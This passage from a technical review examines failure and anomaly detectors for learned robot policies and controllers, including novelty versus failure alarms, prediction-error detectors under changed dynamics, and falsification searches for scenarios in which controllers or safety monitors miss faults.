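The results on a real robot arm were much weaker. The test used 13 tasks with 30 successes and 30 failures each, or 780 rollouts, and held out three tasks at a time. No detector had an AUROC above 0.64 on the unseen tasks. According to the paper, this was because these tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common.

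*SAFE* sets conformal thresholds using successful runs on seen tasks and applies them to unseen ones. Its false-alarm rate stayed close to the target on two of the five combinations of policy and benchmark and exceeded it on the other three. None of the other detectors kept to the target rate on all five either.

### Filtering out harmless anomalies

*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) describes FIDeL, a system that lets its detector respond to any novelty and then screens the alarms. FIDeL divides each camera image into patches and compares them with patches from successful demonstrations. It looks for the most similar moment in the demonstrations, so a robot does not look abnormal just because it works slowly. It then uses conformal thresholds for each patch and moment to determine whether the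 image is anomalous.

If the detector flags the current image as anomalous, a vision-language model receives that image, a description of the task, the matching image from a demonstration and a heat map of the suspicious areas. The model then assesses whether the anomaly threatens the task. It should ignore a person walking past in the background but flag a spilled cup.

Rolland and colleagues recorded the BotFails dataset for this purpose. It covers six domestic and four industrial tasks, with several dozen rollouts per task, and labels anomalies and failures separately. They also tested FIDeL on 20 rollouts of a learned soldering policy. They fitted and calibrated FIDeL only on normal demonstrations, so every anomaly was held out.

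Before filtering, FIDeL separated anomalous images from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.705 on BotFails and 0.867 on soldering, compared with 0.652 and 0.826 for logpZO. When Rolland and colleagues relabeled the harmless anomalies in the soldering task as normal, the share of normal images without an alarm fell by 23%, and the filter recovered part of that loss. The complete system caught 85.8% of failure images, but it raised false alarms on 25.2% of the others and dismissed a few real failures. These figures count single images, so a 25% false-alarm rate could interrupt most successful rollouts at least once unless the system waited for several alarms in a row.

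A more serious problem is that the filter judges harm from the picture alone, without any information about the policy. A green towel in place of a white one would look harmless to most people, and probably to a vision-language model, but the robot in Xu and colleagues' test typically failed with it. BotFails cannot expose this kind of error because a person operated the robot remotely in every recording. Its labels record which anomalies look harmless to people, and a learned policy might handle those anomalies worse than a person does.

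To establish that a change is harmless, a researcher has to compare the policy's success rates with and without it. One success is not enough, because a policy can still succeed under a harmful change. In the sorting task, Römer and colleagues' changes cut the success rate from 89% to 57%, so most rollouts still succeeded. The comparison also needs many rollouts. With 100 independent rollouts in each condition and a success rate near 90%, the difference has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so a real drop of 5 points could easily go unnoticed.

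### The cost of stopping

An alarm on harmless novelty may still be acceptable if a failure would have severe consequences. Römer and colleagues recommend raising an alarm on either score when a failure could endanger people or damage costly equipment, although this produces many more false alarms. *SAFE* notes that a missed failure can be far worse than a false alarm. Whether the extra false alarms are acceptable also depends on the consequences of stopping.

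Suppose a stop costs $S$ whether or not it was necessary, a failure without a stop costs $L$, and a stop prevents the whole loss. Stopping is then worthwhile when the probability of failure $p$ satisfies

$$p>\frac{S}{L}.$$

In Agia's box task, 9% of familiar rollouts and 59% of unfamiliar ones failed. If a stop is between 9% and 59% as bad as a failure, an alarm that stops every unfamiliar rollout and no familiar ones is better than always stopping or never stopping.

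A detector that recognizes failures can do better still. In 100 unfamiliar rollouts, the novelty alarm stops all 100 and costs $100S$. STAC catches 99% of the 59 failures and raises false alarms on 7% of the 41 successes, which makes about 61 stops and 0.59 missed failures. The novelty alarm is cheaper only if

$$100S<61.3S+0.59L,$$

which requires a failure to cost about 66 times as much as a stop. A toppled box that takes a few minutes to pick up is unlikely to meet that condition, but a dropped soldering iron might. The ratio is sensitive to the detector's accuracy, and if STAC caught 95% of failures instead of 99%, the novelty alarm would be cheaper from a ratio of about 14.

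The novelty alarm can also have the advantage of coming earlier. In the unfamiliar rollouts, the alarm based on distance in the policy's embedding came after 1.6 seconds on average, and STAC's came after 14.7 seconds. If the damage happens between the two alarms, STAC's comes too late to prevent it, and the calculation above overstates STAC's value.

Which detector is better also depends on how common harmless novelty is where the robot works. If only 5% of unfamiliar rollouts failed and both detectors kept the same error rates, STAC would stop about 12 rollouts in 100. The novelty alarm would then be the better choice only if a failure were nearly 1,800 times as bad as a stop.

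## Prediction-error detectors under changed dynamics

A detector that measures novelty can raise an alarm when nothing about the machine has changed. A prediction-error detector such as PEDM compares the state that followed with the states its learned model predicted, which seems to give more direct evidence of a fault. However, its error can also rise while the machine works normally, because the model is only an approximation fitted to limited data.

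### Three causes of the same error

Suppose a cart moves at speed $v$, receives a push $u$ at each step, and loses speed to friction that grows with the square of its speed:

$$v_{t+1}=v_t+u_t-c\,v_t^2,\qquad c=0.1.$$

All the training data come from speeds between 0.9 and 1.1. Friction is nearly linear in speed over that range, so the learned model predicts a loss of $0.2v-0.1$ per step, which is never wrong by more than 0.001 there.

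| Situation | Speed | Actual loss of speed | Predicted loss | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Friction doubles ($c=0.2$) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Normal friction, unvisited speed | 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Normal friction, random gusts of ±0.1 | 1 | 0 or 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The error is 0.1 in each of the last three rows, but only the row with doubled friction contains a fault. A threshold on the size of the error therefore flags either all three rows or none.

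In general, let $b$ be the model's average error in a given state under the old rule, $\Delta$ the change that the new rule makes to the average next state, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of whatever is random. The expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s_{t+1}-\hat s_{t+1})^2\big]=\sigma^2+(\Delta+b)^2 .$$

The terms $\Delta$ and $b$ can also cancel, leaving no prediction error even though the dynamics have changed. For example, if the cart runs at speed 2 and its friction coefficient falls to 0.075, it loses 0.3 per step, as the model predicts.

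Ensemble disagreement would not reveal the unfamiliar speed if every network had learned the same straight line. Returning the cart to speed 1 is a more reliable check, because an error from changed friction persists there and an error from the unfamiliar speed disappears. Errors from gusts differ in sign and average out over many steps. An operator can rarely run such checks on a working machine, but a tester with a simulator can change the rule and the visited states separately.

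### Changing one factor at a time

*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, 2026) ran this kind of test on world models, which are learned models that predict how an environment responds to actions. The models were trained on two simulated tasks. In Two-Door, two agents must open a red door and then a blue one. In Give-Way, two agents meet in a narrow corridor, and one must pull into a notch to let the other pass.

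Ghosh then froze the models and measured their one-step errors on seven altered layouts. One agent stayed at its goal, the other started from each reachable position in turn, and both acted at random. The main measure is the error on the altered layout divided by the same model's error on its training layout, so a ratio of 1 means no deterioration. These are the results for models trained on nearly expert demonstrations:

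| Alteration | Ratio, all state variables | Ratio, position only |
|---|---|---|
| Two-Door rotated, mirrored or stretched | Median 1.9 | Usually higher |
| Two-Door, walking into a wall brings the agent out at the opposite wall | About 1.0 | About 1.0 |
| Two-Door, door states set to a combination that cannot occur in the task | 2.4 to 6.4 | Mostly 1.0 or less |
| Give-Way mirrored | About 1.0 | About 1.0 |
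| Give-Way, notch five times as wide | 0.7 or less | 2.1 to 4.9 |

The wall change, which Ghosh calls Wrap, is the negative control. It alters the transition rule but not the room. Since the error did not rise under Wrap, Ghosh concludes that unfamiliar coordinates caused the large ratios on the rearranged rooms.

For anomaly detection, the same result is a missed fault, because the dynamics changed and a detector based on average error would not have flagged it. If a frozen model has learned that walls block movement, its prediction must be wrong when an agent passes through one. A ratio near 1 therefore suggests that few of the sampled steps ran into a wall, or that the model already predicted those steps badly. If 2% of steps met the new rule and their error tripled from a typical level, the overall ratio would be only 1.04. Scoring only the steps into walls would show whether the models'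 errors respond to the change. The control may also be less clean than intended, because Wrap uses only familiar coordinates according to one appendix, but 33% of them are new according to another.

The results for the impossible door states are also hard to interpret, because the ratios in the table come from an appendix, while the main text describes both as near 1.

The averages did not show a much larger effect in Give-Way. The wider notch opened 96 positions that do not exist in the training layout, so the ratios exclude them. One model's median error was 443 on these new positions and 12 on the positions that both layouts share. For another model, the medians were 991 and 13. With noisy observations, the median errors on the new positions were only about 4 and 3 times those on the shared positions. When half of the training actions were random, the gap almost disappeared, because the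 training data covered more of the corridor's variety.

Random training actions had the opposite effect on the three rearranged Two-Door rooms, where the median ratio rose from 1.9 with 1% random actions to 5.3 with 99%. Part of that rise came from the denominator, the error on the training layout. For Ghosh's main model, this error fell by a factor of 2.4 to 21, depending on the observations and the amount of data, so the ratio could rise even where the error on the altered room fell. The ratio still matters because a detector's threshold depends on the clean error. A more accurate model allows a lower threshold, which makes an extrapolation mistake of the same size more likely to cause an alarm.

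### Estimating the hidden parameters

One way to reduce the ambiguity is to estimate the physical quantities that might have changed. Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, did this for a robotic crane. One network encodes hidden parameters, such as motor strength, from the last 64 steps. A world model uses this encoding to help predict the next state. AWARE raises an alarm if the encoding moves far from its usual value or the prediction error becomes unusually large.

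Both networks trained in a simulator that varied motor strength from 50% to 150% of its calibrated value, rotor inertia from 10% to 200%, and payload mass from 0.1 to 2 kg. The test used 240 runs of the real crane with human operators:

- 80 normal runs
- 60 runs with one motor at 75% or 50% strength, within the training range
- 60 runs with one motor at 25% or 0%, outside the range
- 40 runs in which something struck the payload or cable, which the simulator did not model

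Motor weakening within the range is therefore new only in that it happens on the real crane. The tests also include a held-out severity, with motor strengths below the range, and a held-out type of disturbance, collisions. No test run changed rotor inertia or payload mass.

Beddow and colleagues measured average precision, on which a random signal scores 0.17. They estimated the crane's state once with motion capture and motor sensors and once with cameras alone, which gave much noisier readings.

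| Basis for the alarm | Motion capture | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| Parameter encoding | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Either one | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Best rival, also with two signals | 0.90 | 0.61 |

The two signals respond to different faults, as intended. The encoding mostly caught the motors at 75% and 50% strength, and prediction error was far better at catching collisions. Outside the training range, the encoding caught fewer cases at 0% strength than at 25%, although a dead motor is the worse fault. Prediction error caught more cases as the motor weakened. The encoding also helps locate a fault. With cameras alone, Beddow and colleagues correctly identified the weakened motor from the encoding in 88% of cases after about 80 steps (four seconds).

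Their ablations, which remove one feature at a time, used prediction error alone and a version of AWARE with a recurrent world model:

| Version | Motion capture | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Error not divided by the model's predicted spread | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| World model receives the current encoding, not the normal one | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| World model receives raw parameters, not a learned encoding | 0.71 | 0.50 |

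Dividing the prediction error by the predicted spread gives less weight to errors when the model predicts more randomness. The cart's gusts would count for less if the model had learned where they blow. The gain was larger with the noisy cameras, which fits this explanation.

The drop from 0.90 to 0.81 shows a general risk of adaptive models. If the encoding reflects a weak motor and the world model uses that encoding, the predictions become accurate again and the error that should have raised the alarm shrinks. AWARE avoids this by predicting how a crane in normal condition would behave.

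The test did not include unfamiliar but normal operation. Beddow and colleagues acknowledge that a harmless new operating point may cause false alarms. A heavier load would be an obvious test, since payload mass is one of the parameters that the encoding represents. They also used the same crane data to compare distance measures and ways of combining the two signals, and that selection may have raised AWARE's scores slightly.

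### Detecting an abrupt change and recovering from it

A broken part may raise a model's prediction error suddenly, while continued learning changes it slowly. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) uses this difference to monitor a simulated walking robot whose world model keeps training as the robot walks. Every 100 frames, the detector converts the model's loss on predicted transitions to $z_t$, the number of standard deviations above the average of about 100 earlier readings. It then applies CUSUM to $z_t$ with an allowance of 0.5 and raises an alarm when the cumulative sum exceeds 8.

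Yang tested two abrupt changes, doubled gravity and actuators at half their normal gain, but reports detection only for doubled gravity. In three runs, the alarm came two to ten readings (200 to 1,000 frames) after the change. For the sum to rise from zero past 8 in two readings, the loss must average more than 4.5 standard deviations above the baseline. For it to do so in ten readings, the loss must average more than 1.3 standard deviations above. The change was therefore easy to detect, at least in the fastest run.

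None of the three runs had a false alarm before the change, but this is weak evidence that false alarms are rare. If these runs followed the schedule of Yang's other experiments, the detector was active for about 34,000 frames before each change. Three such runs could pass without a false alarm even if the detector averaged one every 34,000 frames. All three runs also started from the same trained robot.

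The moving baseline can also hide gradual drift. If wear raised the loss by one standard deviation over 50,000 frames, each reading would be only about 0.1 above the recent average, well below the allowance of 0.5. Yang leaves gradual drift to future work.

The recovery experiments cover both changes, but they do not test the detector, because Yang triggered each response at the known moment of the change. One robot kept training. A second replaced its dynamics model with a fresh one, and a third deleted most of its old training data and kept the model. The table gives the return (total reward per episode), averaged over three runs.

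| Change | Frames after the change | Keep training | Fresh model | Delete old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | First 30,000 | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| Gravity doubled | Next 60,000 | 256 | 441 | 459 |
| Actuator gain halved | First 30,000 | 172 | 183 | 278 |
| Actuator gain halved | Next 60,000 | 173 | 440 | 467 |

Deleting old data clearly beats continued training and recovers faster than a fresh model. Yang treats the later difference between deletion and a fresh model as a tie. When the detector triggered the deletion after gravity doubled, the later advantage over continued training was 203, the same as with perfect timing.

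A correct alarm can still lead to a worse outcome. When gravity rose by only 50%, the robot that kept training recovered to a return of about 900, while the one that deleted its old data reached about 716. The deleted data were still useful because the dynamics had changed less.

Yang's tests also don't show what causes the prediction error. A walking robot under doubled gravity stumbles into unfamiliar postures, so both the dynamics and the states differ from those its model was trained on. Pushing the robot into similar postures under normal gravity would show how much of the alarm comes from the postures alone.

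### Leaving out one type of failure

Unfamiliar actions can also produce large prediction errors, even when the physics has not changed. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered successful demonstrations of simulated robot-arm tasks, for example by loosening the grip, and ran the altered actions to see which failed. A released world model still predicted success for 79% of 484 verified failures. A detector that compared such predictions with what happened would find a mismatch in most of those runs.

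Their remedy, CureWM, trains the model further on altered demonstrations, including failures and successes. To find out whether this training generalizes to new kinds of failure, they removed all altered demonstrations of one type, trained two models on the rest, and tested them on failures of the missing type. The table gives the share of failures that each model still rated as successes, with the released model before the arrow and the two retrained models after it.

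| Type left out | First group of failures | Second group of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient grip | 81% → 45%, 19% (31 failures) | 60% → 24%, 40% (25) |
| Premature release | 89% → 42%, 56% (36) | 52% → 23%, 23% (31) |
| Contact oscillation | 92% → 54%, 69% (13) | 58% → 58%, 58% (19) |
| Wrist tilt | 83% → 75%, 75% (24) | 58% → 70%, 70% (33) |
| Carry slip | 100% → 0%, 0% (1) | 17% → 17%, 17% (6) |

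Insufficient grip and premature release partly transfer. Wrist tilt hardly improves in one group and gets worse in the other. Carry slip has too few failures to judge. Xu and colleagues did not run this test for a sixth type, in which the arm overshoots as it approaches the object.

Grip and release may transfer because the gripper fails to hold the object in both, so removing one from the training data still leaves a similar failure. Wrist tilt has no close counterpart among the six types. When training included it, AUROC on separate wrist-tilt runs rose from 0.41 to 0.72, so the model could learn this failure but did not generalize to it from the others. AUROC for contact oscillation stayed near 0.51 even when training included it, so its weak transfer may reflect a failure that this method cannot train the model to detect.

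The table also counts only failures, so a model that predicted failure more often for all runs would improve on that measure. On another set of tasks, Xu and colleagues found that CureWM predicted success for only 2.5% of failures but also predicted failure for 99.4% of successes. The leave-one-out test therefore also needs a count of successful runs that the model predicted would fail. The test concerns predicted task success under altered actions, so it is only indirect evidence about detectors of changed dynamics.

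### A monitor based on mutual information

The Information Digital Twin, which Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, propose, replaces a learned predictor with statistics of the recent record. Its main quantity compares how much the state and action $(S,A)$ reveal about the next state $S'$ with the total uncertainty in all three:

$$P=\frac{I(S,A;S')}{H(S)+H(A)+H(S')}.$$

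Here $H$ is entropy in bits, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one side reduces uncertainty about the other. The monitor sorts each variable into three bins and computes $P$ over windows of 300 steps. It also tracks the uncertainty about the next state given the state and action, the uncertainty in the reverse direction, and the difference between the two. It raises an alarm if any of the four quantities moves more than three standard deviations from its earlier average.

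Hafez and colleagues tested 21 trained policies on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They ran each policy under eight mild disturbances, for a total of 168 trials. The disturbances were three levels of action noise, two levels of observation noise, two strengths of external force, and a 10% increase in gravity. The monitor detected the disturbance in 89.3% of trials, compared with 44.0% for the same three-standard-deviation rule applied to reward. Its median delay was 42 windows, compared with 184 for the reward rule.

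The comparison gives the monitor four chances to raise an alarm and reward only one. $P$ alone detected 73.2%.

A larger problem is that the monitor's false-alarm rate is unknown. Each trial continued for about 36,000 steps after the onset, enough for 120 non-overlapping windows. If their scores were independent and Gaussian, a single quantity would cross the threshold by chance in about 28% of undisturbed runs, and at least one of four unrelated quantities would do so in about 73%. The four quantities are related, which lowers the 73% figure, but the monitor checks about 700 overlapping windows, which raises it. The long delay also suggests that chance played a part. Windows start 50 steps apart, so they contain only disturbed data by six windows after a lasting change begins, but a typical detection took seven times as long.

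$P$ can also change while the dynamics stay the same. Suppose a cart moves left or right at random on a ring of four cells. Its position carries 2 bits, its action 1 bit, and its next position 2 bits. The position and action fully determine the next position, so $P=2/5=0.40$. On a ring of eight cells with the same rule of motion, each position carries 3 bits, so $P=3/7=0.43$.

The normal value of $P$ also needs checking. Hafez and colleagues measured 0.33 ± 0.02 and attribute it to a general effect of acting on observations. But if no combination of bins repeated within a window, each entropy and the mutual information would equal $\log_2 300$, and $P$ would be exactly 1/3 for any dynamics. HalfCheetah has 17 readings and 6 actions, so repeats may be rare, although grouping the variables by body part makes them more common. Testing longer windows would help show how much of the value comes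 from the sample size.

Hafez and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyze false alarms on separate clean runs, try a second reinforcement-learning environment, or systematically vary the bins, windows and thresholds. They chose three bins partly because other choices gave unreliable or flat measurements on HalfCheetah, so the test environment also influenced the design. The trials included no delayed sensor, stuck motor or harmless change of task, and no competing detector based on prediction error, such as PEDM. The easiest missing test is to run the same 21 policies without a disturbance and apply the same alarm rule, because the 89.3% means little unless it exceeds the share of those runs that raise an alarm.

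## Searching automatically for scenarios a detector fails

Researchers chose the disturbances in these tests by hand, so the tests could expose only weaknesses that someone had thought to look for. A computer can instead search for weaknesses by running many simulations, using the results so far to choose the next one. In this approach, called falsification, engineers state a requirement, such as "the robot never hits the wall", and the computer searches the simulator's inputs for a case that violates it. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish falsification from the harder tasks of finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure.

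Most falsification tools test controllers. The same method can test a detector if the requirement mentions its alarms.

### Robustness values and search methods

Blind search is slow when violations are rare, so most tools compute a robustness value that shows how close each simulation came to a violation. The value is positive if the requirement holds and negative if the simulation breaks it, while zero is a borderline case that needs a separate check. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a quantity that must stay below 1.0. If its readings are 0.5 and 1.2, the margins are 0.5 and −0.2, and the robustness value is the smaller one, −0.2, because a single violation breaks the requirement. The smaller margin is also used when two conditions must both hold, but if either condition is enough, the robustness value is the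 larger margin.

Random search draws each input independently, without using these values. Optimization methods use them to search for an input that brings the value below zero. For example, simulated annealing starts from a random input, changes it slightly and simulates again. It always accepts a change that lowers the robustness value, and it accepts one that raises the value by $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$. Accepting some worse changes helps the search leave a local minimum. The "temperature" $T$ falls during the search, so these changes become less likely to be accepted. A change that raises the value by 0.1 has a 37% chance of acceptance at $T=0.1$, but under 1% at $T=0.02$. Learned methods train a second policy, often by reinforcement learning, to cause the violation.

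### Two objectives for a detector

Let $r(x)$ be the safety margin in scenario $x$, negative if harm occurs. Let $z_t$ be the detector's score, $h$ its threshold, and $t_L$ the latest moment at which an alarm would still be useful. Then

$$a(x)=\max_{t\le t_L} z_t-h$$

is negative if no alarm comes in time. The requirement is that every run either stays safe or has a timely alarm. Since either is enough, its robustness value is the larger of the two margins:

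$$J_{\text{miss}}(x)=\max\big(r(x),\,a(x)\big).$$

This is negative only if both terms are negative, meaning that harm occurred without a timely alarm. Adding the terms instead would give −2 for a crash with $r=-3$ and a timely alarm with $a=1$, wrongly counting it as a detector failure.

For false alarms, the requirement is that every run either has no alarm or ends in harm. Let $A(x)$ be the highest score minus the threshold over the whole run, because a false alarm is a nuisance whenever it comes. The margin for "no alarm" is $-A(x)$ and the margin for "harm" is $-r(x)$, so

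$$J_{\text{false}}(x)=\max\big(-A(x),\,-r(x)\big).$$

This objective is negative only if the detector raises an alarm in a run that stays safe. The simulator has to record alarms without acting on them, because if an alarm triggered a stop that prevented a crash, the correct alarm would look false. The objective suits detectors whose alarms are meant to signal danger, but not those meant to report every unfamiliar condition.

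*Certified Control* (2021) sets the same two requirements for a safety monitor. The monitor should be "sensitive", acting early enough to prevent harm, and "tolerant", intervening only when necessary.

Whether a failure counts as detected can depend on the deadline $t_L$. In *Dual Stress*, Chahine, Abanes and colleagues (2026) tested two monitors on a simulated car that crosses traffic under a hand-designed controller. They defined the deadline as the last moment when braking could prevent the collision, and required an alarm at least 0.1 seconds earlier. In 78 of the 309 collisions that braking could have prevented, neither monitor raised an alarm in time. An alarm did sound in all 78, typically about 0.05 seconds after the deadline, so without a deadline they would all have counted as detections.

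The start time of the window for $a(x)$ also matters. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) reports that one rule-based monitor raised alarms in 3 of 25 simulated highway crashes, but never within the three seconds before impact. If $a(x)$ covered the entire run, those unrelated alarms would count as timely. Starting the window at the onset of the fault removes most of them.

The two terms may also have different units, such as meters and score units, so the one with larger numbers can dominate the search. Dividing each term by a fixed typical size corrects this without changing any sign.

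### A robot that brakes for a wall

Suppose a robot drives at 4 m/s toward a wall and brakes when its sensor shows the wall 3 m away. If the reading is $d$ seconds old, the robot is already $4d$ meters closer. With friction coefficient $\mu$, it needs about $0.8/\mu$ meters to stop, so its margin in meters is

$$r=3-4d-\frac{0.8}{\mu}.$$

The detector scores wheel slip on the way to the wall. Slippery ground raises the score, but a delay means fewer readings arrive before the deadline. The values of $a$ below are invented to fit that description. Safe runs have no deadline, so their $a$ covers the whole run and equals $A$.

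| Friction $\mu$ | Delay $d$ (s) | $r$ | $a$ | $J_{\text{miss}}$ | $J_{\text{false}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.2 | −1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.25 | 0 | −0.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | −1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
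| 0.25 | 0.4 | −1.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

The detector misses one crash, at friction 0.4 with a delay of 0.4 seconds. A tester who changed only the friction or only the delay from its normal value would not find it. A search for the worst crash would not find it either, because minimizing $r$ leads to the last row, where the alarm comes in time.

The detector also raises two false alarms, both at friction 0.4 with shorter delays, and no threshold would eliminate all the errors. Lowering the threshold by 0.3 would catch the missed crash but leave both false alarms. Raising it by slightly more than 0.3 would remove the false alarms, but the detector would then miss the worst crash too.

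Chahine and colleagues tested changes in friction and sensor delay separately. Cutting friction by a quarter raised preventable collisions from 309 to 402, and a sensor delay of 0.1 seconds raised them to 969. None of their eleven altered conditions combined the two.

A full grid of scenarios quickly becomes too large to simulate as parameters are added. The highway scenario that Cheng and colleagues used has 20 parameters, so testing every combination of just three values for each would require about 3.5 billion simulations.

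### Searches for controller failures

The ARCH competition compares falsification tools every year on shared models. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes six tools and five new synthetic models, added because the field had few benchmarks. The 2026 edition had eight tools (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*). Each tool had ten attempts at a requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per attempt.

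The table covers two requirements for a car's automatic transmission and gives the number of successful attempts, with the mean number of simulations they took.

| Search method | Road speed stays below 120 for 20 s | Engine stays below 4,750 rpm for 10 s |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 (19) |
| Bayesian optimization (ConBO-LS) | 5 of 10 (1,132) | 10 of 10 (14) |
| Reinforcement learning (CRLFal) | 10 of 10 (31) | 10 of 10 (21) |
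| Language model (GLLMPro) | 10 of 10 (1) | 10 of 10 (1) |

Random search works well for the engine requirement but is useless for the road-speed one. ConBO-LS, which fits a statistical model to past results and uses it to pick the next input, had a harder task because it split its 1,500 simulations among all the transmission requirements. GLLMPro prompts GPT-5 for new inputs, giving it the requirement and the results so far. Its first input violated both requirements every time, but the benchmark has been public for years and may have been in GPT-5's training data.

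No tool was best overall, and none that reported results could violate the requirement for a steam condenser with a neural-network controller.

Shi and colleagues built Synthify for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which are slow to simulate because they are large neural networks. Synthify first approximates the network with one or a few linear controllers, which run faster, and uses them to search for violations. When a system has several requirements, Synthify sometimes switches to one it has not yet violated, so that it does not spend the whole search on the easiest. On eight control systems, its success rate was on average 83.5% higher than that of PSY-TaLiRo, an established tool, and it found a single violation 12.8 times faster.

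In *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, 2026), the search controls one car and aims to make other cars crash without crashing its own. On a multi-lane highway, a policy trained by reinforcement learning caused about 155 crashes in 1,000 simulations, while a simpler sampling method caused 118. But each of the policy's simulations took more than three times as long, so the sampling method found about 2.5 times as many crashes per second. With cars following one another in a single lane, the sampling method also caused more crashes in total, 528 to 104.

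Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, use a failure predictor to pick out near misses and then search around them for crashes. Their method found 129% more failures of the driving system than random search did, but it did not search for failures of the predictor.

These tools all test controllers, but most would need little change to test a detector because they treat the simulator as a black box. The simulator would output the detector's score along with the robot's state, and the requirement would be one of the two derived above. A tool that relies on a stand-in controller would have to rerun every candidate scenario with the real controller, since even a small difference in the flight can change the detector's score.

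### Searches for monitor failures

Published attacks on the monitor itself are much rarer. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) treats a simulated collision without an earlier alarm as proof that the formal model behind a car's safety monitor is wrong. A search using $J_{\text{miss}}$ targets the same condition, but the paper's scenarios came from users, and the paper leaves combining the monitors with automatic search to future work.

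Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, searched for failures of a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. For each of 12 combinations of runway, time of day and cloud cover, they rendered the camera's view at about a million positions and headings and computed which starting states led the aircraft off the runway. They then trained a detector on 240,000 images labeled this way.

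The detector caught between 90% and 97% of the dangerous images at a new time of day and at two new airports. Gupta and colleagues had also computed the dangerous states for the test conditions, so they could map the detector's errors. Most errors were near the boundary between safe and dangerous states, where almost identical images have different labels. The detector also did poorly on a runway with yellow lines, which confused the controller and did not appear in the training data. The test checked the detector on sampled states and did not use its mistakes to guide a search for more failures.

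Their results also show why $r(x)$ should measure the outcome. In some states the controller's estimate of the aircraft's position was far off and the aircraft still stayed on the runway, while in others a small error grew into a failure. If $r(x)$ measured the error in estimated position, the search would return the wrong scenarios.

EvoEye comes closest to falsifying a monitor. Cheng and colleagues trained a network to predict collisions within three seconds from the internal messages of Apollo, an open-source driving system, and then searched for scenarios in which the network was wrong. The search starts from a scenario it has already run. If the monitor's errors on similar scenarios are large or vary a lot, the next scenario will probably be similar too. Otherwise, it is more likely to come from anywhere in the allowed range. After every 20 new scenarios, the monitor trains on everything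 collected so far, and the search continues against the updated monitor.

With the same six hours of simulation, searching for monitor errors improved the monitor more than random scenarios or a search for crashes did, by up to 13.2 F1 points on dangerous moments it had previously missed. A search for crashes is therefore a poor substitute for a search for monitor errors, as in the example with the wall. Unlike most detectors discussed so far, though, this monitor learns from crashes as well as from normal driving.

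EvoEye's search objective also differs from $J_{\text{miss}}$. It is the average gap between the predicted risk and the correct label, 0 or 1, over all moments of a run. In the highway test set, a run has about 434 recorded moments, and a crash has about 50 dangerous ones. A monitor that reported zero risk throughout a crash of average length would have an average error of about 0.11. A safe run in which the predicted risk stayed at 0.2 would have an error of 0.2, even though it would raise no alarm at a threshold of 0.5. The search would rank this harmless run above the missed crash, so average error is a poor objective for finding the failures that matter most, although it is a sensible one for choosing training data.

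As of early October 2026, no published study appears to have tested an anomaly detector for a learned controller by searching with either of the two objectives.

### Limits of a found scenario

A scenario with $J_{\text{miss}}<0$ refutes the claim that the detector gives a timely alarm before every harmful outcome in the searched range, but it does not show how often the detector fails. One of the nine runs in the example is a miss, but the failure rate in use depends on how often slippery ground and a long delay occur together. The share of misses among the scenarios tried in a search does not estimate this rate either, because the search is designed to concentrate on misses. Estimating a rate requires random sampling from a stated distribution or a method that corrects for this concentration. Chahine and colleagues sampled 2,000 scenarios at random, so their 78 untimely cases give a rate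 of 3.9%, though only for the kind of traffic they simulated.

A search that finds no violations is weak evidence of safety. Random search failed ten times to find a violation of the road-speed requirement, but CRLFal found one after 31 simulations on average. Even 15,000 random simulations without a violation would show only that violations probably occupy less than about 0.02% of the input space. Part-X, another method in the 2026 competition, tries to calculate limits on that share. For one requirement about gear changes, its upper limit was zero even though it had found violations in all ten attempts, so such limits need checking before anyone relies on them.

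A search will also exploit any unrealistic input that the simulator allows. If the range for the wall example included a five-second sensor delay, the search would probably return a crash that no real robot would have. As when screening faults, the tester should therefore fix the ranges and forbidden combinations before seeing any detector's scores.

Ranges alone do not separate common conditions from rare ones. If the tester has an estimate $p(x)$ of how likely each scenario is, Corso and colleagues describe an objective that can be written here as

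$$J'(x)=\begin{cases}J(x)&\text{if }J(x)\ge 0\\-p(x)&\text{if }J(x)<0.\end{cases}$$

The search first looks for any failure and then for a more likely one. A simpler version subtracts a multiple of $p(x)$ from every value of $J$, but then a negative value no longer always means that the requirement was violated. For example, a likely scenario with $J=0.05$ would get −0.05 after a deduction of 0.1, although nothing had failed.

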